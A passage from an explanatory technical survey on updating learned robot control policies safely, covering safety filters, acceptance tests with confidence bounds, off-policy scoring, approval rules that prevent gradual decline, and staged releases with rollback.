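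Wilkinson and colleagues put such a filter around a large pretrained robot policy without changing the policy. In simulation, the robot avoided collisions in 91.2% of runs, up from 23.1%, and also completed more tasks. The filter covers the whole arm and any object in its grip, whereas an earlier one protected only the end of the arm. In theory, it prevents all collisions as long as the cameras never make an obstacle look smaller than it is. The robot still collided in 8.8% of runs, which suggests that at least one of the theory's assumptions failed in practice.

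A filter like this can stay in place through any number of policy updates, but some policies work much better with it than others. Huang and colleagues point out that each correction can push an arm into positions not covered in its training, where its next movements are unreliable. Braking along the planned path avoids that problem, but it can't get the arm around something that blocks the path. They therefore train the policy on demonstrations that complete the task in different ways, such as along a curve or further to the left, without increasing the total number of demonstrations. On a real arm with obstacles in its usual path, this raised the rate of collision-free success from 0% for ordinary policies to as much as 90%. Engineers should therefore test each candidate policy with the filter running, because one that does well without it may fail once its movements are being corrected.

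### The argument for letting a policy change

The case for free updates behind a fixed safety layer rests on four premises:

1. The envelope excludes the serious harms that the machine could cause.
2. The monitor, meaning the part that checks the limits, receives the machine's true state.
3. The fallback controller can keep the machine safe from every state the envelope permits.
4. The machine can still do its job inside the envelope.

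If all four are true, an update can cost performance but not safety. Version 13 might drop every pouch, but it couldn't hit anyone.

Phan and colleagues define the recoverable region as the largest set of states that contains no unsafe state and that the machine never leaves while the fallback controller is in charge. Suppose the machine is in that region now. If the policy proposes an action that keeps it there, the machine carries out the action. If not, the fallback controller acts, and the machine stays in the region by definition. The machine therefore remains in the region at every later step, however good or bad the policy is.

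The fourth premise does nothing for safety. It is there because a robot that never moves can satisfy the other three.

**Harms the limits don't cover.** Limits on distance, speed and force wouldn't stop the tea-making robot from slowly pouring hot water over someone's hand. According to *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), covering a new harm usually means redesigning or retraining a safety filter. The paper tests a learned filter that accepts constraints in ordinary language, so adding a rule about hot liquids would be easy. But a neural network would then check each movement against the rule, and engineers would have to test that network too.

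**The system may have a wrong picture of its surroundings.** Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers know the system's full state. Their rover has 32 distance sensors around its edge, and the switching rule allows for an obstacle to stick out by 1 cm between two beams. At the sensors' full range of 2 m, the centres of neighbouring beams are about 40 cm apart. The rover's obstacles are at least half a metre across, too wide to fit between beams, but a table leg could go undetected.

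**The fallback can stop working.** If wear reduces the mobile robot's braking from 2 to 1.5 m/s², it needs 1.53 m to stop. If it then switches to the fallback controller 1.2 m from an obstacle, it hits the obstacle at 1 m/s. This can happen without any update to the policy, so somebody has to measure the braking regularly. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) addresses physical failures with a monitor that can trigger the switch when uncertainty grows, and a fallback controller designed to tolerate some faults. The 1.2 m threshold also assumes that the obstacle stays still. Even with unworn brakes, the robot takes 1.1 seconds to stop, and a person walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers 1.65 m in that time, so the robot would have to switch 2.85 m away.

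Some machines can't undo harm once they have caused it. Phan and colleagues also simulated an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with diabetes. Its fallback controller can only turn the pump off, which doesn't remove insulin the patient has already received. The decision module therefore has to block any dose after which blood sugar could fall too low even with the pump off. The group deliberately started with a poorly trained network, which triggered the fallback in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and, after retraining, in none of the remaining 9,600.

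### A shield that stopped the robot

*Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of how these premises fail. It describes a simulated robot system, which its designers found didn't work, in which a fixed decision layer calls on learned skills, each with numbered versions. A shield was supposed to check every action, and the paper also measures a release test and a rollback detector.

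Much of the paper corrects the system's own documentation. For instance, the system's four skill modules are four policies for the whole task that take turns on a timer, although they were supposed to handle successive phases. With a single policy given the same training budget, the peg was still in position at the end of 73% of the runs that had got it there, compared with 2% for the four policies.

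The shield's four rules capped the arm's speed, removed outward movement near the edge of the workspace, kept the gripper out of a forbidden zone and limited force. If the gripper came too close to the forbidden zone, the shield replaced the whole action with zeros. Qin and colleagues ran 50 episodes of each task with the shield on and 50 with it off, injecting bursts of unsafe commands in both cases.

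| Task | Violations, shield off | Violations, shield on | Reduction | Actions replaced with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking | 7,806 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Placing | 9,165 | 70 | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Stacking | 10,072 | 0 | 100% | 99.8% |
| Nut assembly | 8,469 | 152 | 98.2% | 98.0% |
| Placing several objects | 8,847 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Two-arm peg insertion | 6,099 | 3,973 | 34.9% | 75.1% |

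On the five single-arm tasks, the shield prevented nearly all violations, but mainly by preventing the robot from moving. The robot didn't complete any task while the shield was on.

The zero success rate is weak evidence, because only the two-arm task had a nonzero success rate without the shield, and that was 2.0%, or one episode in 50. Untrained networks controlled the robot in four of the other tasks, and the trained stacking policy failed every time even without the shield. The last column is much better evidence, because no policy could stack blocks if the shield replaced nearly all its actions with zeros.

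The main cause was the position of the forbidden zone, a 10 cm square that someone had set in the middle of the workspace. The code added 8 cm on every side, and the resulting 26 cm square covered an area that the arm had to cross. Once the gripper was inside, the shield also discarded any movement that would have taken it out. The rover's fallback controller, by contrast, drives the rover to a place where the network can resume control.

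The original evaluation had another fault. The program looked up the gripper's position under a name that the rest of the code never set, so it used a default of (0, 0, 0). That point was inside the forbidden zone, so the shield blocked every action wherever the arm was. The results in the table come from a separate test that used real positions. The arm still barely moved in that test, which shows that the badly placed zone was enough to stop it.

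On the two-arm task, the shield checked only the first arm, so commands could send the second one out of bounds. The force limit acted as a second speed limit, because it multiplied the size of the commanded movement by 15 and compared the result with a limit in newtons, without measuring force.

Each fault broke one of the premises, and a fairly easy check would have exposed it. Qin and colleagues propose the checks for the forbidden zone and the default position, and the other two checks follow from the faults they describe.

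| Fault | Premise it broke | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The force limit measured commanded movement | The envelope excludes the serious harms | Press the gripper against a force gauge and confirm that the shield responds at the stated limit |
| The shield used a default position | The monitor receives the true state | Compare the shield's position with the robot's reported position at every step, and stop with an error if a reading is missing |
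| The shield checked one arm of two | The monitor receives the true state | Send each arm towards each limit in turn and confirm that the shield responds |
| The forbidden zone covered the workspace | The machine can still do its job | Replay a successful run through the shield before testing any unsafe commands |

The evaluation missed these faults because it recorded violations, blocked actions and computing time, but not whether the robot finished its task. A shield that rejected every action would score best on such a test. Any test of a safety layer should therefore report completed tasks as well as violations, and should use a policy that can complete the tasks when the layer is off.

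Qin and colleagues expect that moving the zone and supplying the real position would take an afternoon, but they do not claim the repaired shield would be safe, because nobody has tested it. In simulation, Wilkinson and colleagues' robot had fewer collisions and completed more tasks with a filter than without one.

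## Testing whether a new version may replace the old one

A safety filter can keep version 13 from swinging the arm too fast, but it does nothing to stop version 13 from dropping more goods than version 12 did. That is the job of the *acceptance test*, the check a candidate has to pass before it may replace the incumbent. Robot trials depend partly on luck, so the test has to allow for a stated risk of error:

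accept the candidate only if L[ρ(candidate) − ρ(reference)] ≥ −ε

Here ρ is average performance, such as the share of picks that succeed, and the reference is usually the incumbent. The margin ε is the loss the operator will tolerate. L is a lower confidence bound, a pessimistic estimate that engineers calculate from the trials so that it exceeds the true difference with probability at most δ. With δ = 0.05, a candidate that is worse than the margin allows has at most a 5% chance of passing. This is usually described as the operator having confidence 1 − δ, or 95%, that the candidate is at most ε worse than the reference.

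If ε is zero, the candidate has to show that it is at least as good as the incumbent, and in practice it usually has to be better to pass. If ε is 0.02, it may be up to two percentage points worse, which can be sensible when an update fixes the pouch problem at a small cost elsewhere. Neither result means that the candidate is safe. Suppose version 12 damages one item in 200 and version 13 damages one in 400. Version 13 is better, but it is still unacceptable to a customer who allows one in 10,000. An absolute limit needs a separate test that makes no reference to the incumbent:

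accept the candidate only if U[p(candidate)] ≤ p_max

where p is the rate of a particular harm and U is an upper confidence bound.

Narrower margins require more trials. If both versions succeed in 95% of picks, engineers need about 60 trials of each to have an 80% chance of showing that the candidate is no more than ten percentage points worse. With a margin of two points, they need about 1,500 of each.

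### What 118 successes in 120 trials establish

The phone-packaging policy trained on 96 robots succeeded in 118 of 120 trials, compared with 95 of 120 before. The improvement is real, and with 95% confidence it is at least about 13 percentage points. The success rate is less certain, because the observed failure rate is 1.7% but an exact calculation rules out only failure rates above 5.2%. If the next version scored 115 out of 120, nobody could tell from those trials whether it was worse.

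The result establishes even less about rare harms. If none of the 120 trials damaged a phone, that would rule out only damage rates above about 2.5%, and at that rate a fleet that finishes 24 episodes a minute would damage a phone every 100 seconds. The calculation also assumes that each trial is an independent sample of the fleet's future work. But all 120 trials took place on two robots, and running a thousand more on the same two would not show how the new version performs on a third robot with a crooked camera.

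The general rule for rare failures comes from the chance that a policy with failure rate p gets through n trials without failing. Engineers want that chance to be no more than 5%:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For one failure in 1,000, this gives 2,995 trials, or roughly 3,000 as stated earlier. The requirement rises to about 4,700 trials if one failure occurs and about 6,300 if two occur.

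This test also rejects many good policies. A candidate that fails once in 2,000 trials fails half as often as the limit allows, but has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. Even a candidate that fails once in 10,000 trials passes only 74% of the time. Ruling out a rate of one serious injury per million picks would take three million trials, so operators have to depend on the safety envelope for harms like that.

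### Scoring a new policy with old data

Version 12 records every pick, and those records can say something about version 13 before it has moved anything. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, turn this idea into an acceptance test. They give each recorded run a weight according to how much more or less likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions:

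weighted score = R × Π_t [π_new(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t)]

R is the score of the run, a_t is the action at step t, s_t is the situation at that step, and Π_t multiplies the ratios for all steps. Suppose version 12 grips the pouch from the side half the time and from the top half the time, and version 13 would choose the side 80% of the time. Each recorded side grip counts 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times, and each top grip counts 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times. If side grips succeed 90% of the time and top grips 50%, version 12 averages 70%. The weighted average is 82%, which is what version 13 would achieve.

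The procedure has four steps:

1. Put a fifth of the recorded runs in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to choose a single candidate.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance from the test set.
4. Return the candidate if the bound reaches the required level. Otherwise return "no solution found" and keep the old policy.

Engineers have to keep the test set out of the search for a new version. If they tried two candidates on the same data and accepted whichever passed, a 5% risk of wrongly accepting a candidate could become 10%, and a real search involves far more than two candidates.

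Thomas and colleagues tested this in simulation on a car that has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The most cautious way of calculating the bound found an improvement with 900 recorded runs. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, needed as few as 50 but relies on an approximation. The procedure accepted a bad policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases, under the 5% allowed.

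The method becomes unreliable on long tasks because the ratios from each step are multiplied together. A run with a ratio of 1.1 at all 100 steps would count as much as about 13,800 ordinary runs (1.1^100), while a run with a ratio of 0.9 throughout would hardly count at all. The weighted average is still correct in theory, but it depends on a few rare runs with very large weights, which probably aren't in the records.

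The loss of precision depends on how much the policies differ and how many steps the task has. Suppose the old policy chooses evenly between two movements at every step and the new one chooses 55 to 45. Scoring the new policy from old data takes roughly 2.7 times as many runs as trying it directly if the task has 100 steps, and about 21,000 times as many if it has 1,000. If the new policy chooses 80 to 20, the figure for 100 steps exceeds 20 trillion. The tea-making robots chose about 240 movements per attempt.

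A more basic obstacle arises for the warehouse arm if version 12 always makes the same movement in the same situation, because its records then contain no data on the alternatives. To get that data, engineers would have to make a working arm try other movements at random, which is itself risky.

*Certified Safety Curation* (2026) avoids the long products by selecting whole recorded runs that incurred no safety penalty and training a policy to copy them. Selection requires only that such runs exist, and they made up 9% to 52% of the benchmark data. The method is therefore good for producing a cautious candidate, but it cannot score an arbitrary one.

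### Separate limits on harm

A single score can hide a dangerous trade. If the arm earns points for speed and loses a few for damaged goods, a faster and rougher policy may come out ahead. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues propose *Seldonian* algorithms, which take their name from a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user defines a measure g of undesirable behaviour, with positive values meaning too much of it, and the algorithm must satisfy:

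Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

D is the training data, and a(D) is the algorithm's output. The algorithm looks for high performance, but no gain in performance exempts it from the limit. A user can set several limits, each with its own δ. If the evidence is too weak, the algorithm returns no solution.

The 2019 paper's medical example is a calculator that decides how much insulin a person with type 1 diabetes should inject before a meal. In a detailed simulation of human metabolism, Thomas and colleagues compared their Seldonian algorithm with a conventional one whose reward already included a penalty for low blood sugar. The conventional algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data.

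This is good evidence that a penalty in the reward cannot replace a separate test. But the limit in this example was relative, requiring only that the new policy not increase low blood sugar compared with the old one. It also applied to an average, in which many mild episodes could outweigh one coma unless the user defined g to prevent that. An operator would do better to set a separate limit for each serious harm, and to make it absolute where enough trials are possible.

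### Keeping the old behaviour where data are thin

Another approach is to train the new policy so that it departs from the old one only where there are enough data, as Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) do in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*. Their algorithm counts how often each action was taken in each situation in the data. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the old policy's probability for that action. The algorithm gives the remaining probability to the best of the actions that meet the threshold.

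Suppose the threshold is 50 attempts and the records contain 400 attempts at the pouch, of which 240 used a side grip, 140 a top grip and 20 a corner grip. Because the corner grip falls below the threshold, the new policy keeps using it 5% of the time, however good or bad it looked in those 20 attempts. The other 95% of the time, the policy uses the side grip or the top grip, whichever did better.

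Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the resulting policy performs worse than the old one by at most a margin ζ. Such theory requires an enormous amount of data. For ordinary training without the copying rule, the paper gives a formula for how many records of each action in each situation would be sufficient. In a world of 25 squares and four moves, with scores between −1 and 1, a margin of 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.95, the formula gives about 8 million records of each move in each square. In practice, researchers choose a much smaller threshold by experiment, and the proof then guarantees very little.

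A variant that can lower but never raise the probability of a poorly tested action has no such proof, but it was safer than the proven version in the group's experiments. The proofs cover only a finite list of situations. A robot's camera rarely produces the same image twice, so a version for robots has to estimate how familiar a scene is, and that estimate can be wrong.

Later work mostly tries to use less data or reduce the damage from errors. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) uses known relationships between situations, so that records from one can inform another. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines safe improvement with a shield. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) lets the learner leave a choice to the old policy when the evidence is weak. This method returned a policy worse than the old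 one in no more than 5% of over 2,000 simulated repetitions, though the decisions were single yes-or-no choices rather than long sequences of movements.

### An acceptance test with damaged candidates

The simulated robot system whose shield stopped the arm from moving also had an acceptance test, which worked better than the shield. Qin and colleagues ran the candidate and the incumbent for 30 fresh episodes each on the two-arm task and passed the candidate if its average reward was no more than 10% below the incumbent's. In each of four training runs with different random seeds, they deliberately damaged three candidates by adding noise to their weights.

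The test rejected all 12 damaged candidates. When the group released every candidate without a test, the damaged versions reduced reward by 14.5% on average. But the group points out that the perfect detection rate means little, because they chose the amount of noise to push the damage well past the threshold. The damaged versions were 16% to 36% worse. A candidate that was 5% worse would usually have passed, which the rule is meant to allow.

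The test also rejected 22.5% of the undamaged candidates. The rates in the four runs were 0%, 0%, 40% and 50%, so the average is a poor prediction for another run. Nor is 22.5% a false-alarm rate, because ordinary training can make a policy worse and nobody established which of the rejected candidates were improvements.

Qin and colleagues' rule compares two averages without a confidence bound. A candidate that is exactly 10% worse therefore passes about half the time, whereas the test defined at the start of this section would pass it at most 5% of the time. Averages from a few dozen episodes can also look more stable than they are. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), three identical runs of the same robot agent completed 30, 30 and 31 of 51 tasks, but the outcome changed between runs on 20 of those tasks. The paper's acceptance rule required at least three more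 successes than the current version and no increase in unsafe episodes, and a change with no real effect had about a 28% chance of passing. With ten such changes tested independently, at least one would pass 96% of the time. The paper uses this lenient rule only to decide what to keep during development and bases its conclusions on separate tests. Teams releasing software to physical machines should also base their release decisions on separate tests.

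Even when a test is strict, a large share of the updates it accepts can fail to be improvements. Suppose one candidate in ten is a real improvement, and the test accepts 80% of the real improvements and 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 candidates, it accepts 80 real improvements and 45 others, so 36% of the accepted updates are not improvements. *BRIDGE* (2026), which proposes an acceptance test for clinical models, therefore judges the test by the share of false improvements among accepted updates, and aims for an upper confidence bound on that share below 10%. An operator can lower the share by making the test stricter or by proposing fewer, better-justified candidates.

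### Checking the results too often

Checking the results as they come in and stopping as soon as the candidate is ahead raises the false-positive rate of an ordinary statistical test, because each check gives the candidate another chance to pass by luck. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026) simulated this with two robot policies that each succeed 56.5% of the time. When the results were checked after every 100 episodes, up to 1,200, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% wrongly promoted the candidate 16.1% of the time.

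Sequential tests let engineers check the results repeatedly, and one kind works like a series of bets. They start with one unit of imaginary money and bet before each trial that the candidate will do better than the incumbent. If the candidate is no better, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. Engineers can stop as soon as they reach 20 units. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) uses bets of this kind to detect drift.

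A good sequential test can also save time. The one in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier methods for comparing two robot policies. *Beyond Binary Success* extends the approach to more detailed measures than success or failure. Recording that an arm completed seven of eight stages gives engineers more information than recording only that it failed, so they may be able to decide sooner.

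### Decline through approved updates

If each new version is tested against the one it replaces and may be up to 10% worse, losses can compound. Five successive losses of 10% leave 0.9^5 = 59% of the original performance, although every update stayed within the margin. Ten losses of 5% leave 60%.

Researchers who test drugs call this *bio-creep*. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for diagnostic software. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears, and allowed a margin of five percentage points on each. Each new version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures took turns. These are the averages after 200 rounds:

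| Approval rule | Versions approved, including the original | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 1.0 | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| Compare with the current version | 9.9 | 71.5% | 71.9% |
| Compare with the original version | 2.2 | 77.9% | 77.8% |
| Compare with every approved version, under an error budget | 2.0 | 77.8% | 78.1% |

When each new version was compared only with the current one, performance fell by about seven points on both measures. Comparing each new version with a fixed reference, the original version, largely prevented this decline, because the total permitted loss is then at most one margin, however many updates are made.

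But a fixed reference doesn't protect later gains, because once the software is well above the original, it can get much worse and still pass. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds and then alternately got worse and better. The original scored 69.7% on both measures. The software ended at 74.9% when new versions had to match only the original, and at 79.9% when they were compared with every approved version.

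It therefore makes sense to compare a candidate with both an old reference and the current version. *InvEvolve* (2026), a system that develops stock-control policies, has one gate that checks whether a candidate is safe relative to a reference policy and another that checks whether it improves on the current champion. If every update must be a real improvement, the test no longer permits any loss, and performance can decline only when a candidate is approved by mistake. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) uses such a rule for a driving policy, and each accepted candidate becomes the next reference. The rule also rejects harmless updates, including a fix for one rare pouch that hardly changes the average.

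The risk of approving a bad policy also grows with each update. The 2015 paper on high-confidence improvement stated that the risk of accepting at least one bad policy over k updates was at most 2δ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to kδ. With δ = 0.05, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 updates, so it no longer limits the risk. If the errors were independent, the risk after 20 updates would be 64%.

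An error budget fixes the total risk in advance and divides it among the updates. An operator who plans 50 updates and wants a total risk of 5% gives each one δ = 0.001. For the failure-free test, this raises the required number of trials from 3/p to 6.9/p, or from 3,000 to 6,900 for a limit of one failure in 1,000. Cutting the risk per update by a factor of 50 therefore takes only 2.3 times as many trials, which seems worthwhile for a machine that can injure people.

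The budget must also cover rejected candidates, or a developer could keep resubmitting small variations until one passed by chance. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) counts every attempt against the budget. Its proof holds even if the proposer is trying to beat the test, provided that the proposer finalizes each version before testing and the tests draw fresh simulated cases. Feng and colleagues instead let the budget renew over a moving window of 15 rounds, because a permanent budget would eventually block useful updates. In a simulation with rapidly improving software, their rule averaged 75.3% sensitivity over the whole run, compared with 77.1% for the rule based only on the current version.

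**Fresh test data.** Neither a fixed reference nor a budget helps if the candidate has been fitted to the test. Suppose engineers try every version on the same 200 bins of goods. When version 13 fails on bin 41, they train version 14 on similar bins. Version 14 passes, but its score is no longer a good guide to how it will handle bins outside the test. Information about the test can leak this way even if nobody copies test data into the training set, because the results influence which candidate the engineers build next.

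Thomas and colleagues describe two procedures, one that discards its test data after accepting each policy and one that keeps it. They recommend keeping the data because larger test sets give more precise bounds and they expect the bias from reusing it to be small, although their theory covers only the procedure that discards it. Keeping the data may be reasonable for choosing advertisements, one of their applications, but it is harder to justify for a robot. *Conservative Meta-Agent Search* (2026), which studies updates to software agents, notes that overlapping test periods invalidate its theoretical guarantee. When each update had separate test data, the measured error rate was 4.8% against a target of 5%. A warehouse could keep a set of goods and bin arrangements away from the training team and replace it after each decision, though it would have to prepare new tests every time.

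None of these remedies deals with changing conditions. Feng and colleagues simulated a case where which of two versions was better depended on when they were compared. Software updated under their error-budget rule ended with 63.3% sensitivity, while the original, left unchanged, had 77.3%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) confirms that the earlier method controls errors only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. Engineers should therefore test versions 12 and 13 side by side on today's goods with the gripper in its current worn state, instead of comparing version 13 with version 12's score from March.

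Test conditions can still differ from those the new version meets in service. *Conservative Meta-Agent Search* states that real deployment would need a larger margin, ε + ξ, where ξ allows for this difference. Its experiments set ξ to zero, and none of them ran live. For a robot, a realistic ξ has to be based on evidence from the workplace, and shadow running can supply some of that evidence before the candidate controls anything.

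## Releasing a version in stages and rolling it back

Version 13 has passed its acceptance test, so the engineers know roughly how it handles the bins they tested it on. They don't yet know how it will perform with dusty cameras, unfamiliar goods, or the one arm with a slightly loose wrist. A staged release exposes the new version to such conditions gradually, so that an unexpected failure affects only a few arms.

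Suppose the warehouse has 100 arms, each of which packs 20 orders an hour. One order counts as one episode.

| Stage | What moves the arms | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Version 13 moves a simulated arm | Crashes, large regressions, bad reactions to sensor faults | Anything the simulator gets wrong |
| Shadow running | Version 12 moves all 100 arms | Slow computation, unexpected inputs, disagreement with version 12 | The effects of version 13's own movements |
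| Limited release | Version 13 moves 5 arms | Real drops, collisions and human takeovers | Rare failures, and conditions those 5 arms never meet |
| Full release | Version 13 moves all 100 arms | Rare failures and effects on the whole warehouse | Slow decline, unless somebody keeps measuring |

Simulation suits tests that would be dangerous or slow on real robot arms. Engineers can delay the camera images by a tenth of a second or cut off a sensor mid-pick. They can also rehearse rolling back to version 12 before they need to do it.

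*Shadow running* connects version 13 to the working arms without letting it move them. Version 13 receives the same images and joint readings as version 12, and the software stores the movements it would have made. After a week, the engineers can see whether version 13 produces its commands in time on the warehouse's computers, whether any arm sends it inputs it can't handle, and how often the safety filter would have corrected it. They also have a list of the scenes in which the two versions disagree most.

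A difference between the versions isn't necessarily an error, though. The engineers built version 13 to grip the pouch differently, so it should differ from version 12 on pouches. Shadow running can't show whether the new grip would have held, because it was never used on a real arm.

### Errors that appear only when the candidate has control

A robot's movements change what it sees next. During shadow running, the next situation depends on what version 12 did:

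s_{t+1} = F(s_t, π₁₂(s_t))

After release, it depends on version 13:

s_{t+1} = F(s_t, π₁₃(s_t))

Here s_t is the situation at step t, π₁₂ and π₁₃ are the two policies, and F is the response of the physical world.

Suppose version 13 would move the gripper 1 mm too far left at each of the 20 steps towards a pouch. In shadow running, version 12 makes the real movement, so the next image shows the gripper where version 12 put it. The log contains 20 separate, harmless errors of 1 mm. Once version 13 has control, its errors can add up, and unless it corrects them, the gripper will be 20 mm too far left when it closes. By then the images may look unlike anything in the training data, which could make the next error larger.

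The comparison can also be unfair to the new version. If version 12 tends to steer the arm into awkward positions, version 13 has to propose ways out of them, even though it would never have reached them by itself.

One partial remedy is to copy the real scene into a simulator and let version 13 act there. Its movements then have consequences, but only the ones the simulator predicts. Simulators tend to be wrong about things like whether a soft pouch will slip out of the gripper, so version 13 eventually has to move a real arm.

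That is the purpose of a *limited release*, which software engineers call a canary release. The five arms should differ in age, position and the goods they handle, because five new arms beside the engineers' office would be a poor sample. The other 95 arms keep running version 12 and serve as a comparison. If a supplier changes its packaging that week, both groups handle the new packaging, so the engineers won't mistake its effects for those of the update. The comparison is fairer if the warehouse assigns orders to the two groups at random.

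Five arms that together pack 100 orders an hour would need 30 hours without a failure to reach the 3,000 trials that rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000. Even a careful limited release will therefore miss rare failures that appear only after the full release, so the operator shouldn't remove the monitoring or delete version 12 as soon as version 13 reaches the last arm.

### A simulated test of the whole sequence

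Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested a sequence of this kind in *Governed Capability Evolution*, using a simulated arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. Several of them also worked on the system whose shield stopped the robot. Each new version of a skill enters a register, goes through four compatibility checks, and is then tested in an isolated simulation called the sandbox. After that, it goes through shadow running. If it passes, it takes control under monitoring, and the system can still remove it.

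The four checks ask the following:

1. Interface: can the rest of the robot's software still call the new version? A version that expects centimetres where the planner supplies metres would fail.
2. Policy: do the existing operating rules and permissions cover everything the new version can do? (Here "policy" means those rules, not the neural network.)
3. Behaviour: how does the new version compare with the old one in success, duration, retries, rule violations, anomalies and recoveries?
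4. Recovery: if the new version fails, can the system still stop it safely and restore the old one?

The recovery check is the least obvious of these and perhaps the most useful. Qin and colleagues give the example of a new version of a grasping skill that grips 40% harder and skips an alignment check. It works faster, succeeds more often and keeps its force below the hard limit, so a team that measured only speed and success would have released it. But the rollback procedure relied on the alignment check, and without it the new version is harder to remove.

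The main experiment compared this sequence with installing every new version at once and with never updating:

| Approach | Task success in the final round | Unsafe activations in the final round | Episodes with rule violations or near-violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 65.5% | 0% | 10.2% |
| Install every version at once | 72.9% | 60.0% | 28.2% |
| Use the full sequence | 67.4% | 0% | 9.4% |

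An unsafe activation occurs when a version is installed and then behaves unsafely. The 60% comes from a simulation in which the researchers deliberately made eight of the 14 candidates for each skill faulty, or 57%, so a rate of about 60% is what one would expect from installing every candidate. It doesn't indicate how often real updates go wrong.

The zero is more informative, but the group acknowledges that it designed the faults to violate at least one of the four checks. Faults that arise by accident in training might be harder for the checks to catch.

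Compared with never updating, installing everything gained an average of 7.4 percentage points and the full sequence gained 1.9, about a quarter as much. These averages don't support Qin and colleagues' claim that the sequence keeps most of the benefit of updating. The differences are uncertain, though. The gap between installing everything (72.9%) and the full sequence (67.4%) has a p-value of 0.094, so it could be chance. Qin and colleagues interpret it as a real but modest loss that their experiment was too small to confirm.

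The paper also gives inconsistent numbers of seeds and update rounds. The abstract and main results give 15 random seeds and six rounds of updates, while the description of the setup gives five seeds and eight rounds. The main comparison must have used 15 seeds, because its statistical test gave p = 0.003 for unsafe activations, and that test can't give a value below 0.06 with five pairs of runs. Several of the other experiments did use five seeds.

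The four checks alone stopped 18 of 24 faulty candidates and accepted all 18 harmless ones. Loosening all the thresholds by 10% cut the share of faulty candidates stopped from 75% to 37.5%, and tightening them by 10% raised it to 100%. Later stages kept unsafe activations at zero in each case.

In a separate test across three settings, from simulation to a workspace shared with people, the sequence blocked every faulty candidate but apparently also refused between 54% and 64% of the harmless ones. The paper labels this figure a false-accept rate, which can't be correct if no faulty candidate got through. Refusing that many good updates slows improvement.

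In the results section, 40% of all detections came from shadow running and 60% from the sandbox. This does not support the abstract's claim that shadow running revealed 40% of regressions that the sandbox missed. In an average run, the sandbox found 48 problems. Shadow running found 17 more cases of drift towards breaking the operating rules, eight cases of unstable retrying (which the sandbox never caught) and some additional timeouts. Nobody counted the regressions that both stages missed, so the share of all regressions that shadow running catches is unknown.

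The group estimates that without shadow running, unsafe activations would have risen from zero to 6.2%. It calculated this from recorded data instead of rerunning the whole experiment. The entire evaluation used one simulated robot, so it did not test releasing a version to part of a fleet.

### What a bad update costs before anyone withdraws it

An operator can estimate the price of releasing a version that might be worse:

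expected extra failures = chance of a regression × hours to detection × robots × episodes per hour × added failure rate

Suppose version 13 has a 5% chance of being worse, and a worse version would fail on an extra 10% of orders. If the operator releases it to all 100 arms and needs two hours to detect the problem, the expected cost is:

0.05 × 2 × 100 × 20 × 0.1 = 20 extra failures

That is an average over good and bad updates. Nineteen in twenty cause no failures, and the other causes 400. Releasing to five arms seems to cut the expected number of failures per update to one, but only if detection still takes two hours.

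Often it doesn't, because the operator has to see a certain number of episodes, N, before a change in the failure rate stands out from chance. Five arms take 20 times as long as 100 arms to supply them. Detection time has two parts:

hours to detection = reaction time + N / (robots × episodes per hour)

Reaction time covers everything that doesn't depend on the size of the release, such as reading the alarm, deciding what to do and sending out the old version. Putting this into the cost formula gives:

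expected extra failures = chance of a regression × added failure rate × (N + reaction time × robots × episodes per hour)

The size of the release affects only the second term in the brackets. N stays the same whether five arms or a hundred supply the episodes.

The table shows what happens after a regression, assuming version 12 fails on 5% of orders, the operator wants an 80% chance of detecting the change with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and people need one hour to react.

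| Added failure rate | Orders needed to detect it | Extra failures with 5 arms | Extra failures with 100 arms | Time until withdrawal, 5 arms | Time until withdrawal, 100 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | about 50 | 15 | 205 | 1.5 hours | 1 hour |
| 1 point | about 3,100 | 32 | 51 | 32 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 0.1 points | about 300,000 | 300 | 300 | 4 months | 6 days |

A small release protects very well against a blatant regression, because most of the failures happen while people are still reacting. It hardly helps against a slight regression, and it delays discovering it by months. With only five arms, slight regressions cause more failures in total than blatant ones because they stay in service much longer.

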